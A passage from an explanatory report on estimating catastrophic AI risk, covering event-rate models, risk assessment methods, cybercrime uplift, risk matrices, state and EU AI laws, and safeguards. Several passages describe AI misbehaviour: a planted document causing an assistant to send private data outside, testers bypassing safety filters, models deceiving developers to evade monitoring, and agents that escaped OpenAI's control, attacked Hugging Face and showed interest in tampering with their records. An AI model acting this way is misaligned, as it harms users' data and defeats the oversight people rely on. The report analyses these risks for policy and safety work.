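where λ is the expected number a year. Over five years this comes to 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

Now suppose a race between developers doubles both event rates, to 40 attempts and 0.2 misalignment events a year, without making the events more severe. λ rises to 0.08, and the chance of at least one threshold event in five years rises to 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. The expected number of threshold events doubles, but the chance of at least one does not quite double, because it also becomes more likely that two or more occur in the same five years.

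Threshold events may not be independent. For example, thieves who steal a model could pass it on to several groups, so one theft could lead to several attacks. If events always came in pairs, an average of 0.2 events in five years would mean an average of 0.1 pairs, and the chance of at least one event would fall from the original 18% to about 10%. However, the harm would be worse when events did occur, because there would be at least two. As long as the average stays at 0.2, no kind of dependence can raise the chance of at least one event above 20%.

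Changing rates can make a much larger difference. If λ started at 0.04 and doubled every year as AI systems improved, the five-year total would be 1.24 expected events instead of 0.2, and the chance of at least one would be about 71%. Strict controls that governments introduced only after a first disaster would not lower that chance, although they could prevent a second.

### Severity depends on the cause

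The calculation uses a different severity estimate for each cause. In general form,

λ = Σ (events a year from cause c) × P(severity above the threshold, given cause c),

with one term for each cause. Cause and severity would be independent only if the second factor were the same for every cause, and the formula does not require that. Separating them is a step in the analysis, which the analyst completes by putting them back together.

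Someone who skipped this step would count 1.1 events a year, of which 0.04, or 3.6%, pass the threshold. This pooled share gives the right total until the mix of causes changes. If companies halve successful misuse by checking who their users are, the true total falls to 0.03 a year, but the pooled share gives 0.022. If misalignment events double instead, the true total is 0.06 and the pooled share gives 0.044. Pooling works only when every cause changes in the same proportion, as in the example of the race.

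Insurers use a model with the same structure. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from its basic version, the compound Poisson process, in which the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

N(t) is the number of events so far, and each Z is the loss from one event. In the basic version, all losses come from a single distribution, which does not depend on how many events occur. An analyst of AI risk could apply this version to each cause separately, with one process for misuse and another for misalignment, and then add the total losses.

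Intent is one reason to expect different severity distributions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a state-backed group that prepares to knock out a large part of the US power grid, wanting to cause billions of dollars of losses but not enough damage to guarantee retaliation. A ransomware gang wants its victim to stay solvent enough to pay. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible has neither reason to limit the damage, so even "misuse" may be too broad a category for a single severity estimate.

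How quickly the harm unfolds and whether people can intervene also matter. People can stop a slow attack partway through, while a system that conceals what it is doing may give them no warning. This is why the example gives misalignment the higher share, but someone who expects developers to catch most misaligned behaviour early would choose a lower one.

If the race between developers also led them to monitor their systems less closely, the share of misalignment events that pass the threshold might rise from 20% to 30%. If both event rates also doubled, λ would be 0.1 and the five-year chance would be about 39%.

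### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment to make such estimates for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and estimate how likely each sequence is, often from the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can break a modern AI system down into parts like these, and that it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Their version of the method therefore uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities, and has roughly six steps.

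1. **Describe the system.** The assessors record what the system is, how people will use it, which safeguards it has and what period the assessment covers. They also choose how detailed the assessment will be.
2. **Go through its aspects.** These fall into four groups: capabilities, domain knowledge (such as biochemistry), affordances (such as internet access) and impact domains, the parts of life where harm could occur. For each aspect, the assessors imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, hold the others fixed and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from a system that does something dangerous well and harm from one that does something useful badly.
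3. **Trace pathways.** The assessors work forwards from an aspect to a harm and backwards from a harm to the aspects it would require. In one example, an attacker plants a document in a collection that an AI assistant consults. The assistant later retrieves the document, follows the instructions hidden in it and sends private data to an outsider.
4. **Choose a severity band.** There are six, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with reference points for deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other kinds of harm.
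5. **Choose a likelihood band.** There are nine. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. The assessors estimate each step of the pathway given the steps before it, for example P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).
6. **Produce a report card.** A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card shows the highest level found for each group of aspects, and a separate log preserves every scenario with its assumptions and evidence.

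The fifth step makes clear where other kinds of evidence belong in the estimate. If testers got past a system's safety filter in 30% of their attempts, Wisakanto and colleagues would treat this as partial evidence about one step in a misuse pathway, after checking how closely the tests resembled real use. The 30% isn't the probability of harm, because an attacker must also want to do harm and succeed at the remaining steps.

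Assessors using this method start with what the system can do and consider causes, such as misuse and misalignment, later as part of the pathway. This suits a company assessing a single model, since the same knowledge of biochemistry could help a terrorist or a misaligned system. The method also allows totals by cause, but a reader would have to re-sort the logged scenarios to get them.

Reporting the highest level avoids the double counting that comes from adding overlapping scenarios, but it has drawbacks. A system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same reported level as a system with 50 such scenarios. The reported level also tends to rise with effort, because assessors who look at more scenarios have more chances to find a high one. When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues again take the highest well-justified estimate, to avoid underestimating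 risks. Taking the maximum twice could make a safe system that was assessed thoroughly look riskier than a dangerous one that was assessed hastily, so comparisons between systems are fair only if the assessments were equally thorough. When they described the tool, it was a spreadsheet in early user testing.

### Estimating what AI adds to cybercrime

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI or with it, trade this breadth for detail. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each one, they estimate the expected annual loss in dollars as

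number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues' most fully documented example is a ransomware gang of about ten people that breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data and encrypts the originals. To estimate how many such gangs would exist without AI, they assume there are 700 "affiliates", groups or individuals who use ransomware supplied by others, and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They assume that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software weakness. This leaves about ten gangs, and they estimate that each makes around 200 attempts a year.

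To succeed, a gang has to get through a series of steps, such as gaining entry, moving through the network and copying the data. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the one before. Small improvements can therefore add up. With ten steps at 80% each, an attack succeeds about 11% of the time. If AI raised every step to 88%, it would succeed about 28% of the time. (These percentages are illustrative and don't come from the study.)

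To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two tests of hacking ability. Cybench consists of 40 competition problems, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task and every easier one, then to estimate each factor again. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part in a two-round Delphi study, with a discussion between rounds. Each scenario required about 50 estimates per expert, so the human experts assessed only the ransomware scenario just described. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

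The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. A system able to solve every task in both tests would raise it further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a study that measured only how much AI improves an attacker's success rate would miss some of the added risk.

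In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues say part of the fall is an artefact, because the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed.

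The human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the differences between their estimates are a reason to doubt the model's results for the other eight. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, the experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in risk than the model's, in some cases more than ten times larger. The eight simulated scenarios may therefore understate how much risk AI adds. But they also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

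### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics can reasonably question the evidence for such figures, even for cybercrime, which has far better records than misalignment. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. The baseline for ransomware plausibly ranges from 1 to 40 gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, so the yearly total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000. One source that Murray and colleagues consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. They calculate that this would mean about 160,000 a year for each individual criminal, a figure that probably reflects what the source counted as an attempt more than what the criminals did.

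Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. This is a good reason to use the method to organise an argument, but it doesn't show that the totals are accurate. Someone who thinks there are 100 gangs can change that one number and see how the estimate changes, which isn't possible with the statement that AI "significantly increases" the risk of ransomware.

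Carpenter and colleagues are more worried about events that nobody has imagined, and whose risk nobody has therefore estimated. They propose that one team should write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, should estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers for estimates of cost. For its terrorism insurance programme, it had them estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, time of day and wind. An insurer can look up which of its policies cover the area. The exercise is a good precedent for estimating the severity of an unprecedented event, but not its likelihood, because insurers aren't asked how likely such an attack is.

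Heavy tails make severity hard to estimate as well. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if rare, enormous events account for much of the total. Suppose 999 attacks in every 1,000 cost $1 million and the other one costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an analyst with records of 100 attacks would have a 90% chance of seeing only the smaller losses and estimating the average at $1 million. A convenient formula can hide the problem completely. Carpenter and colleagues give the exponential distribution as the simplest option for losses, before moving to a more general model. An exponential distribution with the correct average of $11 million would make a $10 billion loss practically impossible.

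Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that people account for this poorly when estimating an average. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately and reporting the probability that losses exceed a given amount, as in Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. For catastrophic risks, this seems better than reporting an average, which depends almost entirely on the tail, where analysts know least.

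Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands to address the criticism of false precision. An assessor who can't choose between 2% and 4% may still be confident that the answer lies between 1% and 10%. But for a pathway with many steps, a single band can be too narrow. If an assessor might be wrong by a factor of ten on each of five steps, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of more than 100. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors assign several bands to one scenario and have them record how much the result depends on each assumption, but they leave formal error bars to future research.

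### The trouble with risk matrices

A risk matrix, a common tool in engineering and business, is a table that converts a likelihood band and a severity band into a risk level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such tables can put risks in the wrong order. For example, a matrix might rate a 1% to 10% chance of 10 to 100 deaths as "low" and a 10% to 100% chance of 10 to 100 deaths as "medium". It would then rate a 9% chance of 90 deaths below a 20% chance of 11 deaths, although the expected number of deaths is 8.1 in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

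| | Likelihood | Deaths | Rating | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 11% | 11 | Medium | 1.2 |
| Risk B | 9% | 99 | Low | 8.9 |

Risk B is about seven times as large by expected deaths but gets the lower rating. Risks in the same cell of this matrix can differ by a factor of almost 100. Cox found that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks. They did worst when frequent risks were mild and rare risks were severe, and following the matrix could then be worse than choosing at random. The invented example of misuse and misalignment has this pattern, and many real lists of AI risks probably do too.

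An assessor who works in orders of magnitude cannot tell 9% from 11%, so a matrix loses little real information when it puts those two estimates in different bands. This justifies using a matrix to separate the obviously serious risks from the trivial ones, but not to rank risks that are close together or divide a budget. Wisakanto and colleagues want decision-makers to read the risk levels together with the full log, which contains the original estimates. Anyone choosing between two risks with similar levels should compare those estimates directly.

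### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who study floods and earthquakes usually divide risk differently:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

One formula for risk multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Exposure is who or what the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. Some versions also divide by the capacity to cope. The formula is more of a checklist than an equation, but it includes the condition of the people and systems at risk, which a record of cause and severity leaves out.

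Suppose a program spreads by exploiting a weakness in software that 300 hospitals have connected to the internet, and the software's maker has released a patch. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate by British agencies that 10% of devices may still lack a patch four months after its release. At that rate, the program could shut down 30 hospitals. If 40% lacked the patch, it could shut down 120. An analyst who recorded only the cause (misuse) and the severity (30 hospitals) could not explain why the number was 30 rather than 120, or how to reduce it. The numbers would be the same if a misaligned agent or a careless tester had released the program.

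The formula is less useful for existential harm. If people everywhere lost control over their future, exposure would be close to 100% and nobody could escape, so the analyst would have only the hazard and how easily societies could be overwhelmed left to assess.

Multiplying the three factors can also mislead, because it treats them as unrelated. Suppose a gang has time to attack only 20 of the 300 hospitals. If it chose at random, about two of them would lack the patch. If it scanned for unpatched hospitals first, all 20 could lack it. Criminals seek out vulnerable targets in a way that accidents do not, and a misaligned system with a goal of its own might do so too. The analyst therefore still has to know the cause before combining exposure with vulnerability.

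## How do laws and company safety policies combine cause and severity?

Laws on advanced AI seldom require anyone to calculate a risk. Those in California, New York and Illinois instead set a minimum amount of harm and list a few ways it can come about, and a risk must meet both conditions. AI companies' safety policies also combine cause and severity, but they describe the danger mainly in terms of what a model can do.

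### California's definition, part by part

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk". A risk must meet every part of the definition to qualify. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, has the full text.

| Part | Requirement | A case that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | The risk is "foreseeable and material" | A danger that no developer could have anticipated |
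| Contribution | Developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm | Attackers use a model only to correct the spelling in a ransom note |
| Severity | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost | An attack that kills exactly 50 people |
| Single incident | The harm arises from one incident | Bad medical advice kills 200 patients in unconnected cases |
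| Route | The model does one of three listed things | An agent overloads a power line by mistake |
| Exclusions | The harm doesn't come from information already available in similar form, lawful federal activity, or software to which the model made no material difference | A model repeats instructions from a published book |

The three listed routes are:

1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
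2. acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The first route is usually misuse, and the third is usually misalignment. The second can be either, since a criminal might launch an agent and leave it to work, or the agent might start an attack that nobody wanted. The routes closely follow the examples in the law's findings, where the legislature mentions "malicious uses and malfunctions" and lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

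The oversight condition in the second route can treat equally destructive attacks differently. Suppose two gangs each use the same model to destroy $2 billion of property. One gang gives the agent a target and leaves it unsupervised, while the other approves every step. Only the first attack clearly fits the definition. If the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had destroyed that much property, lawyers would have had to argue about whether the hackers' reviews, some as short as two minutes, were "meaningful" oversight. A gang that supervises its AI carefully is no less dangerous, although ordinary criminal law already applies to it.

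The $1 billion threshold covers intangible property, which could include data, but not a fall in the value of shares. The fall in share prices in the 2010 flash crash would therefore not have counted towards it.

Computing power and revenue, rather than the definition, determine which companies the law covers. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that makes such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

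Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", which have lower thresholds. One person's injury is enough if it results from a loss of control or from someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights. But stealing the weights of a model that could help to design a pathogen isn't a critical safety incident if nobody has yet been hurt. The reporting rule therefore depends mostly on realised severity, even when the potential severity is obvious.

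The one exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face matches two of the three routes, as an unsupervised cyberattack by agents that had evaded OpenAI's control, but it did far too little harm to pass the severity test. Whether a developer would have to report a similar attack could therefore depend on whether the agents' interest in tampering with their records amounted to deceiving the developer.

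### New York and Illinois

New York had already passed a law with a different threshold, the RAISE Act. The original bill defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

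The amendment replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that it also requires the harm to come from a single incident. An attack that injures 60 people now passes the severity test, but injuries to 120 people in separate incidents no longer do. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same routes and exclusions as California's, and it doesn't count a fall in share values either.

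Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the state's definition "virtually identical" to the other two, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as consistent with them. The Illinois law and New York's amended Act take effect on 1 January 2027.

The states differ more in enforcement than in the definition itself. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York can also seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the state's law, sets the same 72-hour limit and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

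The states also differ in how they plan to revise their laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but that review doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's regulator must recommend any updates it thinks are needed to any part of the Act, and the Illinois text has a similar provision. If AI systems begin to cause mass harm by a fourth route, officials in New York and Illinois will have a regular occasion to propose adding it.

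### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. The Act's legal definition of systemic risk specifies a hazard and a level of severity but no cause. The Code's chapter on the most advanced models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, has four lists in Appendix 1.

| Part of Appendix 1 | What it describes | Examples |
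|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | What is at stake | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| Nature of the risk | How the harm spreads and whether people can undo it | High velocity, chain reactions, harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" |
| Sources | What could give rise to the risk | Hacking ability, misalignment with human intent, weak security, the motivation of malicious people |
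| Specified risks | What every company that signs must always assess | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation |

The first three lists separate cause from consequence more clearly than most of the frameworks discussed earlier. An analyst can begin with a threat to public health, ask how quickly it would develop and whether anyone could reverse it, and then look for its sources. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue written to help people draft such codes. It uses similar terms, describing risk sources as "causally upstream of harms".

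The four risks listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mix events with uses of a capability. Loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", is an event, while cyber offence and harmful manipulation are uses of a capability. The weapons entry covers "attacks or accidents", so it includes both misuse and mistakes. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths for any of the four. It relies instead on the AI Act's requirement of a significant impact and on words such as "large-scale".

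Companies must assess the four specified risks, and they must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as CSET explains in its account of the chapter. The Code suggests they start by considering economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. The assessment can therefore cover structural harm, which California's three routes do not allow. But each company decides for itself which of these additional risks its model poses.

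The list of sources also omits competition between developers, though it includes the vulnerability of the places where people use AI systems and interactions between those systems. A company that follows the list could examine its model and customers thoroughly without asking whether racing a competitor had shortened its tests.

Once a company has identified a risk, it must "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate can be a number or an entry in a matrix, such as the Code's example of "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself and has to justify. Gipiškis and colleagues consider this decision arguably the hardest step in the process, because it needs moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that a company's engineers or managers shouldn't make the moral judgement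 alone.

### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

The Code's rule on acceptable risk depends much less on probability than its rule on estimating risk does. Companies must sort each specified risk into tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". Other measures, including estimates of the risk, are optional. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's capabilities. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

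An invented example shows why a capability can be a useful substitute. Suppose that somewhere between 1 and 100 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that nobody can narrow the range. Each group has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with unrestricted help from a particular model.

| | 1 group a year | 100 groups a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes a year without the model | 0.001 | 0.1 |
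| Expected successes a year with the model | 0.02 | 2 |

The analyst can't say whether to expect one attack in 50 years or two every year, but the AI model multiplies the expected number by 20 in either case. Tests of a model's capabilities provide evidence about that multiplier, but not about how many groups will attempt an attack. A capability threshold is in effect a decision that some multiplier is too large to accept without safeguards, however many attackers there are.

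Safeguards can change the result even when the model's capability stays the same. Suppose only 5% of the groups can get past them and the rest carry on without AI. The average chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%, so the model roughly doubles the expected number of attacks instead of multiplying it by 20. This is why it makes sense for a company to require stronger protections for a model that crosses a threshold rather than refuse to build it. But the company still has to know that 5% of groups, and not 50%, can get past its safeguards, which involves some of the same difficulty as estimating likelihood.

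The substitution can fail in other ways. If the model makes weapons seem easy to build, more groups may try, and the multiplier for each group will understate the increase. A high score on a written test may overstate how much the model helps in a laboratory, where people need practical skill. The Code requires companies to leave a safety margin for such errors, and its drafters appeal to the precautionary principle where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment.

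Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has separate capability thresholds for non-novel (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons. The distinction is reasonable because doctors may already have tests, treatments or vaccines for a known pathogen, and investigators have records of earlier attempts to use it. A new pathogen could spread before anyone recognised it. A model can cross the first threshold without crossing the second, because it might help an amateur reproduce a known agent but be no use to an expert trying to invent one.

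Neither threshold includes the probability of an attack. Both use the model's ability to help as a proxy for likelihood and the novelty of the weapon as a proxy for severity. But novelty is an imperfect guide to severity. A release of smallpox, a known disease, could kill far more people than a new poison that has to be given to each victim separately, yet a ranking based only on whether a weapon is known or novel would put the poison first.

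OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a numerical standard for severity in its April 2025 version: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. To qualify for tracking, a risk also had to be plausible, measurable, "net new" (meaning that it went beyond what people could do without the model), and either instantaneous or irremediable. (OpenAI's rules may not stay as they were, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite them after the attack on Hugging Face.)

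The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm" without giving a number of deaths. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model might pose a heightened risk of such harm if the company added no safeguards. Some of these levels concern misuse through weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, and others concern misalignment and the automation of AI research.

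These policies are voluntary, but California's law limits how far a company can rely on its own definitions. A developer concerned only about thousands of deaths must still describe how it deals with an attack that might kill 60 people, because the law sets the threshold at 50. Large developers can also face penalties for breaking a framework they have published, which makes their promises more credible but gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. To limit this vagueness, New York's amended Act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California's law requires them to describe only how they approach it.

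### Harms that fall outside the rules

A severe harm can fall outside California's definition for several reasons. The last column gives the type of risk under which a company could consider the same harm in the EU. The harm would still need to have the features the AI Act requires, including a connection to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Harm | Why it falls outside SB 53 | Possible place in the EU Code |
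|---|---|---|
| A model gives bad advice on drug doses and 200 patients die in unconnected cases | No single incident and no listed route | Public health |
| An agent running a power grid overloads a line by mistake and 80 people die | No listed route | Major accidents |
| A gang approves every step of an AI-assisted cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | The agent has human oversight | Cyber offence |
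| Automation puts millions of people out of work | No deaths, property damage, single incident or listed route | Economic security |
| A ruler uses AI surveillance to abolish elections | No deaths, property damage or listed route | Democratic processes and fundamental rights |

Fraud is a borderline case. Suppose an agent with no human supervision cheats 2 million people out of $1,000 each. Theft by false pretence is on SB 53's list. If the whole campaign counts as one incident, the loss is $2 billion, twice the severity threshold, but if each victim is a separate incident, the largest loss is $1,000. The law defines a "critical safety incident" but not an "incident", so a court would have to choose between these readings. A company's planning for such fraud could therefore depend on how it expects a court to count incidents.

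In its findings, the California legislature says it set some of the law's limits to balance the benefits of AI against its risks, avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and get timely information about the most advanced systems. It also conceded that smaller developers' models might need a further law one day. It gave no reason for the single-incident condition or for choosing only three routes. The lead drafters of the EU chapter explain its narrow scope in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, because the AI Act's definition concerns risks specific to the most advanced models.

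One plausible reason for requiring a single incident is that it makes responsibility easier to prove. If the bad advice on drug doses raised deaths among 100,000 patients from 2,000 to 2,200, a statistician might notice the extra 200, but often nobody could say which patients had died because of the model. After a single poisoning of a water supply, by contrast, investigators would have a place, a date and perhaps a record of what the attackers asked the model. New York's Act states that a large developer remains free to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for a harm.

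This reason would be stronger if SB 53 made developers liable for deaths. Instead, it penalizes them for failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow a framework, and for misleading the public. A developer can test whether its model gives bad advice, and publish the results, without knowing which 200 patients the model killed. A definition that included harm built up over many incidents therefore seems workable for the duties to plan and disclose. It makes less sense for the duty to report incidents within days, because the harm might not have happened on any particular day.

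OpenAI's requirement that a risk be instantaneous or irremediable has a different justification, which is that people can correct a gradual harm as it happens if they notice it and are able to act. Gradual disempowerment is a counterexample if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because the process would weaken the institutions that people would need to stop it. A company could still track such a harm as irremediable, but the harm would not meet the requirement that it be measurable. Companies can test whether a model helps to make a weapon, but they have no comparable test for how much one model contributes to citizens' loss of influence.

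Rules for individual companies are also poorly suited to structural causes. If changing one company's behaviour would barely affect a risk, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, then a description of how that company manages the risk won't help much. This is a fair defence of SB 53 as a law about developers, but it means someone else has to be responsible for structural harm, and the definition doesn't assign that responsibility to anyone.

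Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. This complaint applies even to the listed risks, because the state cannot penalise a company until someone discovers that it has broken its framework. The audits in the Illinois text would partly address this, since the auditor would see unredacted documents and report departures from the rules. But an auditor checking compliance would have no reason to look for a kind of harm that the rules leave out.

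A harm outside these definitions may still be illegal or regulated under other laws. California and New York both state that the duties in their laws add to those in other laws. The patients' families might sue the hospital or the developer, and the police can arrest the gang whether or not it supervised its agent. These remedies are least useful for the workers and the citizens in the table. Automating the jobs may not have broken any law, and the ruler who abolished elections may control the courts.

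## Does the separation help in choosing safeguards?

Laws such as SB 53 require companies to describe how they reduce catastrophic risks, but largely leave the choice of safeguards to them. Grey and Segerie think separating cause from severity makes this choice easier. It helps an analyst see where to intervene, based on the cause, and which risks to prioritize when resources are scarce, based on the severity.

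Loss of human control is a good test because it can have several causes. In this case, the cause is a better guide to safeguards than the outcome. Shah and colleagues treat loss of control as three problems. Somebody may deliberately set a dangerous system loose, a system may escape against its developer's wishes, or people may hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Shah and colleagues expect safeguards against deliberate release to look more like safeguards against terrorists who want weapons than like safeguards against a system that escapes by itself.

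### Matching safeguards to causes

Shah and colleagues pair each of their risk areas with a general approach.

| Risk area | Aim | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them | Train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use, restrict risky models to vetted users, protect the weights from theft |
| Misalignment | Build a system with the intended goals, and limit the damage if that fails | Use AI to help people oversee AI, train the system on a wider range of situations, restrict and monitor what it can do |
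| Mistakes | Catch errors that nobody intended | Keep AI out of extreme-stakes decisions, check its actions before they take effect, release it in stages |
| Structural risks | Depends on the case | Often new norms or institutions |

Causes and safeguards match closely here partly because Shah and colleagues separated their areas by the safeguards each one needs. Other classifications by cause may not match safeguards as closely. In Critch and Russell's taxonomy, for example, misalignment can appear under several types, so an analyst who knew only a risk's type would not know whether to work on oversight.

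Knowing the cause of a risk also isn't enough to determine who has to act. A developer that vets every customer achieves little if attackers can switch to a less careful competitor, so Shah and colleagues want all leading developers to adopt the necessary protections. Their approach to misuse also assumes that dangerous capabilities will come from models that a few companies control. If attackers could assemble the same capability from parts that were easy to copy, guarding any one part would be pointless.

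Structural risks can't all be paired with a common set of safeguards. Shah and colleagues set them aside because each often needs its own response, and because a developer can rarely create the norms or institutions required. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships, surveillance that makes dictatorships more stable, and weapons that let a state attack without admitting it. An analyst who sees a risk labelled "structural" at least knows that correcting one model won't be enough. Technical work can still help. If developers knew how to reliably train models towards loosely worded social goals, regulators could require them to do so.

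### How much protection, and how early?

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and then fixing them. Rules that come too early can sacrifice benefits without making anyone safer. Staged release suits risks such as self-driving car crashes, but not harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, because even the first one must be prevented. For example, Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation before they tested a bomb.

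Severity therefore affects when protection has to begin, but it isn't the only consideration. Early precautions rest on little evidence, so they are more likely to be useless or harmful. Shah and colleagues postpone work on some dangers from superintelligence, even though these could be the most severe, because nobody yet knows which capabilities would produce them. They can justify this only if capabilities improve without large sudden jumps, which they assume.

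An analyst also needs to know how long a safeguard takes to build. If securing a model's weights takes two years and a dangerous model could exist in one to three years, the work is already urgent. A company that can add a filter in a month can wait for test results before adding it.

The right amount of protection depends on how likely the harm is and how much the protection costs, as well as how severe the harm would be. Shah and colleagues would add expensive protections against misuse only when tests suggest that a model can contribute to severe harm. They would then have testers try to defeat the protections. Because real attackers may put in much more effort, the testers would get advantages such as full knowledge of how the protections work.

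### Seven dimensions instead of one cause

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin divides causes more finely. He describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions and links those dimensions to countermeasures.

| Dimension | What the analyst asks | Examples of countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone intend the harm? | If so, verify customers and disrupt malicious use; if not, improve accountability and investigate failures |
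| Competency | Does the AI do something dangerous well, or something useful badly? | Test for dangerous capabilities, or make the system more trustworthy |
| Entity | Does the risk come from humans, AI or both? | Test capabilities for humans; make agents' activity visible for AI; plan how people and AI work together for both |
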